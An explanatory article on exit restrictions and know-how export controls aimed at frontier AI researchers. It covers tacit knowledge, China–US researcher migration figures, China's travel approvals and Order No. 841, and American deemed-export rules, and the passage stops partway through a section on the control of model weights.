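# Exit restrictions and know-how export controls on AI researchers

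## What leaves when an AI researcher leaves

Exit restrictions and know-how export controls are measures by which a government tries to keep technical expertise from reaching other countries. An exit restriction stops people from leaving a country or requires them to get permission first. A know-how export control lets people travel but requires a licence before they share certain knowledge with foreigners, sometimes including colleagues in the same office. States have used such measures on artisans and weapons scientists, and some now use them on people who work on frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. China requires some AI staff to get approval before they travel, and American export law covers some of what researchers may teach foreign colleagues in the United States.

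How much these measures can achieve depends on what a researcher actually carries across a border, and on how many researchers cross it.

### What a frontier lab knows

An AI company's most visible asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without knowing how its makers produced it. But the weights are of limited help in building a better model. That takes know-how, which is the practical knowledge needed to build something, whether written down or held only in people's heads.

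Much of what a departing researcher takes is knowledge of how to set up a training run. This includes the size and shape of the model, the order of the training stages, and settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far the weights shift at each step. It also includes how to choose the data: which web pages to throw out, how much computer code to mix in, and how often to repeat the best material. A lab tries many ideas on small models and drops most of them, and a researcher who remembers which ones failed can save a new employer from testing them itself. Researchers also take their experience of debugging. A run spread over thousands of chips can go wrong because of one faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a rounding problem, and at first these may all look the same (the model's error suddenly jumps). An engineer who has seen several large runs through will often recognise a cause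 that a newcomer with the same manual might spend a week looking for.

Published papers cover only part of what a departing researcher knows. Authors mostly report what worked, and companies now share less even about that. According to AlgeriaTech's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for their latest models.

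Some unpublished knowledge is secret but easy to pass on. A learning-rate schedule, for example, is a few lines in a settings file that an engineer could recite over the phone. A feel for when a training run is about to fail is harder to pass on. It is tacit knowledge, the part of know-how that people cannot fully write down and that others learn mainly by working with them. The distinction matters for law because a duty of confidentiality can protect a secret setting but does little to restrict a skill.

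### Lasers and bombs

The idea that scientists hold tacit knowledge goes back to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it empirically in a well-known paper, *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed laboratories that were all trying to build a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one early in 1968, but the work was classified for two years and announced only in 1970. The technical difficulty was sending an even electrical discharge through the gas, where an arc would normally form. Collins picked the case partly because it had a clear test of success (the laser either worked or it did not) and partly because there were few enough groups to interview in depth. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

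Laboratories that had not built the laser before failed to produce a working one from the published description, even with specific instructions from the designers. They succeeded after someone visited a laboratory that had one, hosted a visitor from it, or kept in close conversation with its staff. The original builders could make the laser work but could not list everything that made it work. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described science as "more about learning a language or culture" than about following formulae.

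Repeating another group's result can take a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) discusses Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, which Western scientists did not repeat until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the argument to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article. They define explicit knowledge, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which people can therefore store and copy by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. Their evidence was the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers. In a popular account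 for The Independent, they wrote that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be difficult and turning it into a bomb to be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb, and a later programme would have to reinvent much of it.

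This is weaker evidence than the laser study. Designers have reason to rate their own judgement highly, and there is no comparison group of states that had the documents but lacked the people. An American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists, selected for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, to produce a credible weapon design using only unclassified material. They succeeded, but they did not have to build the weapon, and Los Alamos had needed thousands of people for that stage.

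AI differs somewhat from both cases. A description of a laser omits details its author never noticed, but a training script includes such details, so a stranger who runs it on similar hardware will get much the same result as its author. Outsiders also have a lot to build on, since several Chinese companies publish both papers and model weights. To that extent, code and documents contain more of the knowledge in AI than they did in the laboratories Collins studied, so a departing researcher carries a smaller share of it.

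Experience is worth more, however, when mistakes are expensive. A physicist could afford to get a £1,000 laser wrong several times. An AI team can test ideas cheaply on small models, but some faults appear only at full scale, where each mistake uses up scarce computing time. Know-how alone is also not enough. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs for a nuclear weapon, including physicists and chemists, fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money and institutions able to run a large project. AI development similarly needs chips, electricity and data centres, and an engineer who joins a lab without them can make little use of her skill. How much of frontier training depends on tacit knowledge remains a matter of judgement, but a plausible guess is that one arrival usually saves a competent team some months and seldom enables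 it to do something it otherwise couldn't.

### Four points of control

A training engineer at a frontier lab in her own country might spend some months teaching a foreign colleague to recognise the signs of a failing run. He then has know-how that he may one day take home, although neither of them has left the country. The state can require the employer to obtain a licence before she teaches him. American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and calls it a deemed export.

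When a lab abroad offers a researcher a job, the state can stop her from leaving with a formal exit ban or a passport hold, in which an employer or agency keeps her passport, with or without a legal order. Only exit restrictions keep the researcher herself in the country, along with the skills she could not write down. They are also the least targeted measure, because they block personal travel, such as a trip to a family funeral, as well as a move to a rival lab.

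After a researcher leaves the country, the state can still forbid its citizens to do certain work for certain foreign employers and punish those who disobey. Enforcement then depends on whether officials can learn what she does at work abroad, and on whether she has property or relatives at home or plans to return.

A researcher can disclose secrets at any time, and a contract or a security clearance (a government's permission to see classified information, given to people who pass vetting and accept continuing duties) may bind her not to reveal particular things from her first week at the lab until her death. Such a duty works well for training recipes and datasets but much less well for judgement. If she steers her new team away from an idea she knows has failed, she uses her old employer's know-how without repeating any of it, and an investigator would struggle to prove anything.

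### How many researchers move

The most commonly repeated figure for movement between China and the United States is 30 to 1. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reported thirty Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States for every one who "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described this as a "reverse move" from the United States to China.

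*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research. It recorded where each had studied and now worked, and defined origin as the country of a person's undergraduate degree. In 2022, the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States to American-origin researchers working in China was 46 to 1. The ratio doesn't count moves between the two countries, but Carnegie's description of it as a balance of "talent flows" probably encouraged people to read it that way.

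Under this definition, the ratio does not count Chinese graduates who return from America as moving to China. It leaves out researchers like Yang Zhilin, who took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. The smaller side of the ratio also represents very few people. About 34 per cent of the sample, some 3,500 people, worked in the United States. Even if all of them had Chinese first degrees, the "one" would stand for little more than a hundred researchers. The 2022 figure rested on a much smaller sample, so the fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence for any conclusion.

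The same study's figures on where researchers work are more reliable. China's share rose from 27 to 41 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while the American share fell from 46 to 34. Of those with Chinese first degrees, 69 per cent now work in China, up from 57. The United States still keeps 89 per cent of its own graduates. Ma and Yang also give a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China "in 2025". These too look like differences between where people studied and where they work, not one year's migration. In the sample of some 10,000 people, 13 per cent took first degrees in the United States and 34 per cent work there, a difference of about 2,100 people.

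*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is a smaller study but gives better evidence on actual moves. It followed up on 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three were in other countries. The sample is small, and everyone in it had settled into an American institution before the worst of the political tension. Even a low rate of departure can include the people who matter most. The ten who went to China were Yang, two people who founded companies, two who took leading posts at large technology firms and five who became professors at top universities.

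Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote seven papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Among the internationally mobile ones, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China, as had most of the 80 who once held an American affiliation. This does not contradict the figure of 87 who stayed, because a list of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company will naturally include many who live in China, so the percentage cannot serve as a rate of return. More tellingly, 145 of the 271 authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China, so no American control on departures could have applied to them.

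Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports in its headline that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year. But the full report measures net flow, arrivals minus departures, which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025 on a twelve-month rolling average. The underlying data identify talent only outside China, so they cannot show how many people move between China and the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang saw signs that more Chinese researchers now stay in China from the start, which fits Carnegie's retention figures. IANS notes that the effects of the most recent American visa restrictions and research cuts may not show in the conference data yet, because many of the researchers in the data chose their country years ago.

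If movement declines further, it may decline unevenly. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects the elite to remain able to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li writes in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026).

### Two motives

How a government should interpret these figures depends on why it wants control. It may want to keep a lead over a rival. In that case, delaying the rival is valuable even if the rival eventually catches up, and the destination matters a great deal. An engineer who moves from San Francisco to London weakens the US position far less than one who moves to Beijing. A government with this aim also wants its own researchers to keep working productively and foreign ones to keep arriving, so a control that deters recruits can defeat its purpose.

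A government might instead have joined an AI slowdown, a deliberate limit on the pace of frontier AI development set by a company, a state or an agreement among states, and want to stop people from evading it. A researcher's move to London would then matter as much as a move to Beijing, if London had the chips and stood outside the limit. A researcher who quietly continued the work in a data centre at home would undermine the slowdown just as much, and exit restrictions would not stop her. Past migration is a poor guide to how many researchers would leave under a slowdown, because the 87 who stayed did so while American companies and universities were paying them to do AI research. Nobody knows how many would have stayed if the work they most wanted to do had been off limits.

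## China's travel approvals, passport holds and exit bans for AI staff

The travel approvals that China requires of some AI staff do not appear to rest on any published rules, and nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from journalists quoting anonymous sources. Since September 2026, a published regulation has also let ministries stop people from leaving the country, but only if they have broken export-control or similar rules. An engineer who has broken none of these rules may still need permission to travel.

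### Advice, passports and permission

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States (summarised for Reuters in Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that a foreign government might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. The Journal compared such a detention to Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request during the first Trump administration.

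The advice also covered travel to American allies, and it applied to robotics and other sensitive industries as well as AI. Executives were advised to travel only if they had to, tell the authorities their plans before leaving, and report afterwards on what they did and whom they met. GZERO Media (2025) described these as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, not an official travel ban. The practice predated the news story. In 2024, the founder of one large AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States on instructions from Beijing. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, though Timsina's summary gives no reason.

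In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported stricter travel controls at DeepSeek. According to NDTV, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. The Information cited three anonymous sources, according to *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*, a short item from The Verge. The stated purpose was to stop leaks of information that might count as trade secrets or even state secrets.

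The travel restriction at DeepSeek was a passport hold. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* cautions that nobody had established whether the company or the government ordered it, or how many people it covered. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200, so the number cannot have been large. Officials were taking an interest in the company by then, and in Zhejiang, where High-Flyer is based, they were reportedly screening potential investors before letting them meet the management.

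Later accounts confuse the dates of both stories. GZERO Media and Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* date the Journal's report to Saturday, 1 March. Time zones probably explain the discrepancy. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, written in May 2026, makes a larger mistake by placing the passport hold "earlier this year". The same article has DeepSeek staff handing over their passports shortly after the release of the company's R1 model in January 2025, and Asia Business Daily reported the hold one month after the Paris summit. Both details point to March 2025, more than a year before anyone reported wider controls.

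Bloomberg reported those wider controls on 26 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), government agencies had begun requiring some people who did advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval from "relevant authorities" before travelling overseas. The requirement covered those whom the authorities considered strategically important. In 2025 officials had told executives which countries to avoid but left the decision to them, whereas the new controls require official approval for travel to any country.

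In the Fortune newsletter *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, Nusca (2026) reports that the restrictions covered founders, researchers and executives, but that it was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role. For years, China had held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies. Nusca considers the focus on AI and the extension to private companies new.

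The Next Web's article also reports that top engineers at these other companies surrender their passports to their employers. Nusca and The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* summarise the same Bloomberg report but mention only a duty to seek approval. It is safer to treat passport holds at private AI companies other than DeepSeek as unconfirmed.

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement had spread to some families. The spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now needed government approval even for short trips abroad, according to 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*, an account for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The rule did not ban all travel by the executives or their relatives, and it was unclear whether it applied to the family of every restricted person. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада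 Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that two of Bloomberg's sources knew of specialists whom government agencies had already told to get their relatives' trips approved. Beijing planned to add more people to the list over time.

Officials may restrict relatives' travel so that they can keep allowing business trips. A chief scientist whose children are in Beijing will probably come back from a conference in Vienna, but officials can be less sure if the whole family is on holiday in Europe at the time. This motive is a guess, and officials may simply worry about what relatives know.

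Three news organisations, working separately over nineteen months, have described consistent and increasingly strict controls. Their reports are decent evidence that the controls exist, but much weaker evidence about how they work, because each report relies on a few anonymous sources. None of the three organisations named the agency that decides, or explained how long approval takes, how often officials refuse it, or whether people can appeal a refusal. The Next Web wrote of several thousand researchers but gave no source for the figure. The many other articles about the controls add little evidence, since most of them repeat Bloomberg's reporting.

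### Manus

The best-known individual case concerns the founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Manus began in China and was later based in Singapore. The American company Meta bought it for about $2 billion, and in April 2026 the Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the purchase. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls this blocking the acquisition, but the companies had already begun to combine before the demand. 黃 reported in late September that Meta was separating the two companies' operations and data systems.

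Nusca also reports, in a short newsletter item, that China stopped the co-founders of Manus from leaving the country. The item gives neither the agency responsible nor the legal basis. The Associated Press story and 黃's article both discuss the blocked deal without mentioning any travel restriction. The claim is plausible, but it has less support than the blocking of the deal.

If the bar did happen, the new exit regulation cannot have been its basis, because Nusca was writing in May and the regulation took effect in September. The authorities could have used an older national-security clause or simply told the founders not to go. Either would have given them considerable influence over the sale, because Chinese officials have far more power over founders who are in China and want to leave than over a Singapore company or an American buyer.

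Officials tightened control over investment at about the same time. The Next Web reports that in late April the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and several other bodies told AI companies including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to turn down American capital in upcoming funding rounds unless they had clearance. Several start-ups were considering moving their legal home back to mainland China.

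It is unclear whether the Manus affair caused the travel controls. InternetUA reports that Chinese officials worried more about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus. But 黃 points out that no evidence directly connects the affair to the restrictions on families, and the advice against travel to the United States and the passport hold at DeepSeek both came more than a year before Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal.

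### The national-security clause in the 2012 law

The general law on leaving China is the National People's Congress's *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013. Under Article 11, citizens may leave only after border officers have checked their passport or other travel document and let them through. Article 12 lists the people officers must turn back.

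Most of the list is based on fairly definite facts. Officers must stop anyone who has no valid travel document or who evades inspection. They must also stop criminal suspects, defendants, people who have not finished a sentence, and anyone a court has barred from leaving because of a pending civil case. Someone who has committed a border offence, or whom another country has sent back for illegal work or residence, may also face a ban of fixed length.

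Article 12(5) is much less definite. It lets a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, stop any citizen from leaving the country because national security or national interests "may be compromised". The person need not have committed an offence, and no court is involved. The clause does not name a department or set a maximum term, and Article 12 does not require anyone to tell the person before she reaches the airport. International human-rights law calls for more precision in restrictions on departure. A ministry that decided an engineer's knowledge was a matter of national security could use this clause to keep her in China even if she had obeyed every rule.

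Article 12(6) covers other circumstances set out in laws and administrative regulations. The State Council issues administrative regulations, so it can add grounds for exit bans without the legislature's approval.

Article 28 covers foreign nationals who work at Chinese companies. It has no equivalent of the national-security clause, though it also allows grounds set out elsewhere. The difference matters for Chinese-born researchers who have become citizens of another country. China does not recognise dual nationality, and Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, note that a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily acquires a foreign nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. A researcher who became Canadian after settling in Toronto is therefore a foreigner under the exit law when she visits Shanghai, even if she never handed back her Chinese identity card.

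### Order No. 841

On 31 July 2026 the State Council published Order No. 841, a 19-article regulation on leaving and entering China, which took effect on 15 September. Much of it covers matters such as travel safety, false visa applications and the agencies that arrange people's paperwork. The main provision for AI staff is one sentence in Article 4 that lets ministries ban people from leaving China over breaches of technology rules (State Council, 2026).

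A ministry can use this power only against a Chinese citizen who has violated export control rules, rules on the import and export of technology, or "other regulations". The need for a violation is the main limit on the power. Song and Guan conclude that the authorities may not use it to restrict anyone solely because of their occupation or employer.

Article 4 is less clear about how much proof of a violation a ministry needs. It also provides for bans on people who obtained travel documents by fraud, but only after the authorities have punished them with administrative detention. The sentence on technology has no such condition. On a plain reading, the ministry seeking the ban can decide whether the engineer broke a rule without waiting for a court or a formal penalty. A Globe and Mail story that appears in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes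 the power as covering people "suspected of" violations. The regulation does not use that phrase, but its effect could be similar.

The violation must also be one that "may endanger" China's industrial or technological security, so a ministry need not show that any harm occurred. For example, if an engineer emailed a controlled design file to a friend in Seoul who deleted it unread, the ministry could still argue that sending the file created a danger. Article 4 defines neither industrial nor technological security, which leaves the ministry to judge what counts.

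The "relevant competent departments of the State Council, including the commerce department" make the decision. The Ministry of Commerce is the most likely to do so because it administers most technology-export rules, but the wording allows other ministries to act too. Border officers carry out the decision without reviewing it. Provincial governments cannot use this power.

Article 4 sets no time limit on a ban for technology violations, although its other bans last between six months and three years. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a briefing for multinational companies, points out the missing limit, as do Song and Guan. A ministry could set an end date in a particular case, but Article 4 does not require one or provide for any review. For someone whose knowledge will be out of date in two years, an open-ended ban could easily outlast the reason for it.

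Article 6 requires the authority that decides on an exit ban to tell the banned person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to challenge it. The wording covers anyone lawfully barred from leaving, so it seems to apply to bans under the national-security clause of the 2012 law as well. That would be an improvement on Article 12 of that law, which doesn't require notice.

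But the authority does not have to give notice if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". A ministry that bans an engineer for endangering technological security can often argue that explaining the ban would endanger national security. Border officers then pass on only what the ministry has given them. Song and Guan read Article 6 as requiring notice before the ban begins, but the article does not mention timing, and an engineer could still learn of her ban at the departure gate.

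Under a separate part of Article 4, a citizen who takes part in unlawful or criminal activities overseas that endanger national security and interests may face a ban of six months to three years, starting from her return to China. An engineer who has already left may therefore face this risk when she returns, even for a family visit. A provincial government can decide on the ban after an embassy or similar body has checked the facts. HRIC (2026), the newsletter of Human Rights in China, singled out Articles 4 and 6 as the parts of the order that most deserve attention.

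### What counts as a violation

Order No. 841 applies only if someone has violated China's technology rules, so its reach depends on what those rules forbid. They can cover conversations as well as shipments and files. Under the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, a Chinese citizen or company counts as exporting a controlled item when they send it out of the country or provide it to a foreign organisation or individual. Controlled items include technology and technical data, so an engineer who explained a controlled process to a foreign colleague in Beijing could need a licence. A separate government catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which need a licence first. Since 2020 the restricted list has included software that recommends content to users by analysing their data.

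Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices and spoken communication could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. They name AI among the fields whose research staff need particular care. They also advise a review before an employee joins a competitor overseas or a company moves a core team abroad. This is cautious advice from lawyers to clients, and it does not mean that every such move is illegal. It suggests that an engineer may struggle to tell whether she has complied. She can check whether she copied any files, but it is harder to be sure whether her answer in a job interview described a controlled technology.

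In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce issued a much more explicit rule for the rare earth industry. Its Announcement No. 62 required licences to export technology for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets from them. It defined export to include providing the technology to foreign organisations and individuals inside China through teaching, joint research, consulting or employment, which resembles a "deemed export" under American rules. The ministry also required Chinese citizens to get permission before giving substantial help to rare earth mining, refining or magnet-making abroad.

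A month later, after a trade truce with the United States, the ministry suspended the announcement until 10 November 2026. Unless it has extended the suspension, the rule has applied again since then. The rule does not cover AI technology, but the ministry could reuse its wording in a similar announcement on methods of training AI models. Such an announcement would greatly widen what counts as a violation under Order No. 841.

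China's outbound-investment rules deal with companies that move staff abroad. The State Council published them on 1 June 2026 as Order No. 837, and they took effect a month later. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, they restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders" and organising people to work in other countries, and also cover guidance and training given abroad. A Chinese start-up moving its engineers to Singapore ahead of a sale to an American company would now have to consider these rules as well as the export rules.

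The regulation's wording fits employers and investors better than individuals. If an engineer resigns, answers a job advertisement and buys her own ticket, nobody has dispatched her. A foreign company that recruited eight members of one team and arranged their flights and visas would be less clearly outside the regulation, because that looks much like organising people to work abroad. The regulation may also affect someone who spends three months advising her Chinese employer's subsidiary in Malaysia, because she is giving guidance abroad even though she hasn't changed jobs.

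### An engineer with an offer from Singapore

A hypothetical engineer who trains language models at a private company in Hangzhou has accepted a job at an AI company in Singapore. She has a valid passport, faces no criminal case or lawsuit, and has no record of border offences. She has copied no files and told her new employer nothing about her current employer's methods.

The definite grounds in Article 12 of the 2012 law do not apply to her. The technology provision of Order No. 841 does not apply either, because she has violated no export or technology rule. Even if a ministry correctly thought her departure would be very damaging to Chinese industry, it would still need a violation to use that provision. The clause on conduct abroad does not cover her because she has done nothing abroad. The outbound-investment rules probably do not cover her either, because she found the job herself.

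Article 3 of Order No. 841 requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons when they apply to leave. Immigration officers may question them about those reasons and ask for documents and electronic data. If a researcher tells an officer that she is going on holiday, and he finds a contract for a job abroad on her phone, she has made a false statement, and he can refuse to let her leave for that reason alone. An innocent person who is nervous about mentioning the job could therefore create a legal problem for herself.

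A State Council department could still bar her under the national-security clause, Article 12(5), if it decides that her departure may compromise national security or interests. Ministries have had this power since 2013, and they can use it even if she has committed no violation. Song and Guan's assurance that a job or an employer is no ground for a ban applies to the technology provision of the new order, and the older clause contains no such limit.

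The reported approval practice could affect her much sooner. If officials consider her work strategically important, she may need approval before any trip overseas. Her clean record would not exempt her, because Bloomberg's sources say officials choose people for their work and their importance to the country. She would then need the authorities' permission to join a foreign competitor, and they would have little reason to grant it.

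It is uncertain whether border officers would stop her if she went without approval. Song and Guan discuss a similar question for public officials, many of whom need their organisation's consent to travel. They regard failing to get that consent as an internal matter in most cases. Border officers can enforce a ban only when a competent authority has formally imposed it and told the immigration authorities. If the same reasoning applied to a private engineer, an officer who found nothing against her name should let her through. But the agency that required the approval could also put her name on the border list under Article 12(5), and she might have no way to find out beforehand.

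If a researcher's employer has her passport, it hardly matters whether she is on the border list, because Article 11 requires her to present a travel document and she has none. No ministry has decided to ban her, so she has no decision to challenge and nobody has a duty to send her written reasons. She could report the passport as lost and apply for another, but that would be a false statement, and under Article 3 the authorities could refuse to issue a replacement. In practice she would have to persuade the company to return the passport, perhaps while also asking it to accept her resignation.

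If she does reach Singapore, the technology provision becomes more relevant to her than it was in Hangzhou. Her new colleagues will ask how she would fix an unstable training run, and some of what she knows may fall under a Chinese control list. If she explains it without a licence, she may violate the provision, which she had not done when she left. She can go on living in Singapore, but if she returns to Hangzhou for the new year holiday, a ministry could stop her from leaving again and would not have to say for how long. Some people in her position would stop visiting home, and others would turn down the job.

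### The official assurance and the use of the power so far

The new regulation worried many people with no connection to AI. Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident, told the Globe and Mail that he had felt no panic until posts about 15 September filled his social media. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, responded in the week before the rules took effect. It said the measures targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities and did not concern ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

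Officials from the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Immigration Administration had already presented the order in similar terms at a press briefing. According to Song and Guan's summary, the order was mainly meant to fill gaps in the rules on the safety of Chinese travellers, the entry of foreigners and the agencies that handle travel paperwork. The consultancy Trivium saw the technology provision differently, calling it another sign of how serious China was about preventing the transfer of key technology and know-how.

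The assurance is fair as a description of Order No. 841. The power it describes requires a breach of technology rules, so a teacher going on holiday to Thailand has little to fear from it. The assurance is less helpful to the engineer in Hangzhou, because the agency's statement concerned only the new rules. She also has a legitimate reason to travel and has done nothing illegal, but the reported approval practice does not depend on whether someone has broken the law.

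Neither 黃's article nor InternetUA's, both written two weeks after the order took effect, names anyone whom a ministry has barred under the technology provision. The restrictions on families that they describe look like an extension of the approval practice, because Article 4 concerns the person who committed the violation and doesn't mention her spouse or children. The lack of named cases is weak evidence that ministries are holding back from using the provision, because Article 6 often lets them keep a ban secret, and a banned engineer who hopes to travel again has good reason to avoid journalists. Ministries may also have had little need for the new power so far, since they can already keep the people they care about most in the country by withholding approval.

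## Deemed exports and the licensing of knowledge shared at home

Unlike the engineer in Hangzhou, an engineer in San Francisco does not need her government's approval to take a job in Singapore. But while she is still at the lab, some of what she teaches foreign colleagues counts as a deemed export under American law, and her employer may need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This currently matters a good deal to people who design advanced chips but very little to people who train models, because the government's control list has no entry for training methods.

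### How the rule works

Before the engineer explains something technical to a foreign colleague, her employer should start with the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of goods, software and technology that may need a licence. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), in which the letter E marks technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the export regulations that defines an export, applies the deemed-export rule to technology and to source code, the version of a program that people can read, but not to object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. Anything within BIS's jurisdiction but not on the list is classified as EAR99, which seldom needs a licence except for embargoed countries and certain prohibited users and uses.

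The rule applies only if the colleague actually receives the information, which BIS calls a release. This can happen when he inspects a machine or reads a plan, or when someone tells him or writes to him about it. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national accelerator laboratory in California, also lists hands-on training with controlled equipment. The rule can therefore cover some of the tacit knowledge that Collins's laser builders passed on during visits, if the technology is on the list.

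Giving the colleague a password can amount to a release if he uses it to read controlled files, but letting him hold an encrypted copy that he cannot open does not. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has long held that letting foreign users run a program on somebody else's server is not an export if they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. In November 2026 BIS narrowed that position for large amounts of computing power, but someone who only types questions into a lab's model still does not receive its weights.

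The colleague must also be a foreign person, which excludes U.S. citizens, permanent residents and refugees. BIS treats the export as going to the country of his most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A man who was born in Shanghai, became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a visa counts as Canadian. In 2004, the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended using country of birth instead. BIS asked for public comments on the idea in 2005 and dropped it the following year.

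Finally, the employer checks whether it would need a licence to send the same technology to that country. If so, it needs one to share the technology with the colleague, unless one of BIS's standing exceptions applies. The employer applies for the licence. Since 2011, employers have also had to state on the form for several kinds of skilled-worker visa whether they need such a licence for the person they want to hire.

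### Published work and fundamental research

BIS does not control technology that is already public through journals, open conferences or websites. It also exempts manuscripts that researchers send to editors or conference organisers in the hope of publishing them, and ordinary teaching in courses listed in a university's catalogue.

The fundamental research exclusion also covers unpublished work. It applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A company can briefly delay a paper while its lawyers check for patentable ideas and still keep the exclusion. The exclusion does not apply if the company keeps the right to suppress the paper altogether, because the researchers are then not free to publish.

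A frontier lab benefits less from these exclusions than a university does. Under BIS's rules, once a company decides to keep a research result proprietary, the export regulations cover the technology in it. Most of what the large labs know about training is now proprietary, so BIS has jurisdiction over it. To require a licence, though, BIS would normally also need an entry for the technology on the Commerce Control List.

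The exclusions also mean that if BIS listed a training method, an engineer might need a licence to explain it to one Chinese colleague, but her employer could post it on the internet for every lab in China to read. BIS has closed this gap for some encryption software and for computer files used to make gun parts. It could try to do the same for AI, but would face constitutional objections.

### The rise and fall of the control on model weights

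BIS came closest to controlling frontier AI models themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put model weights on the control list for the first time. BIS argued that advanced models could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

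The new entry was ECCN 4E091. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a law firm's account, explains that it covered models with unpublished weights that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, although an exception covered many companies from 18 partner countries. The entry excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

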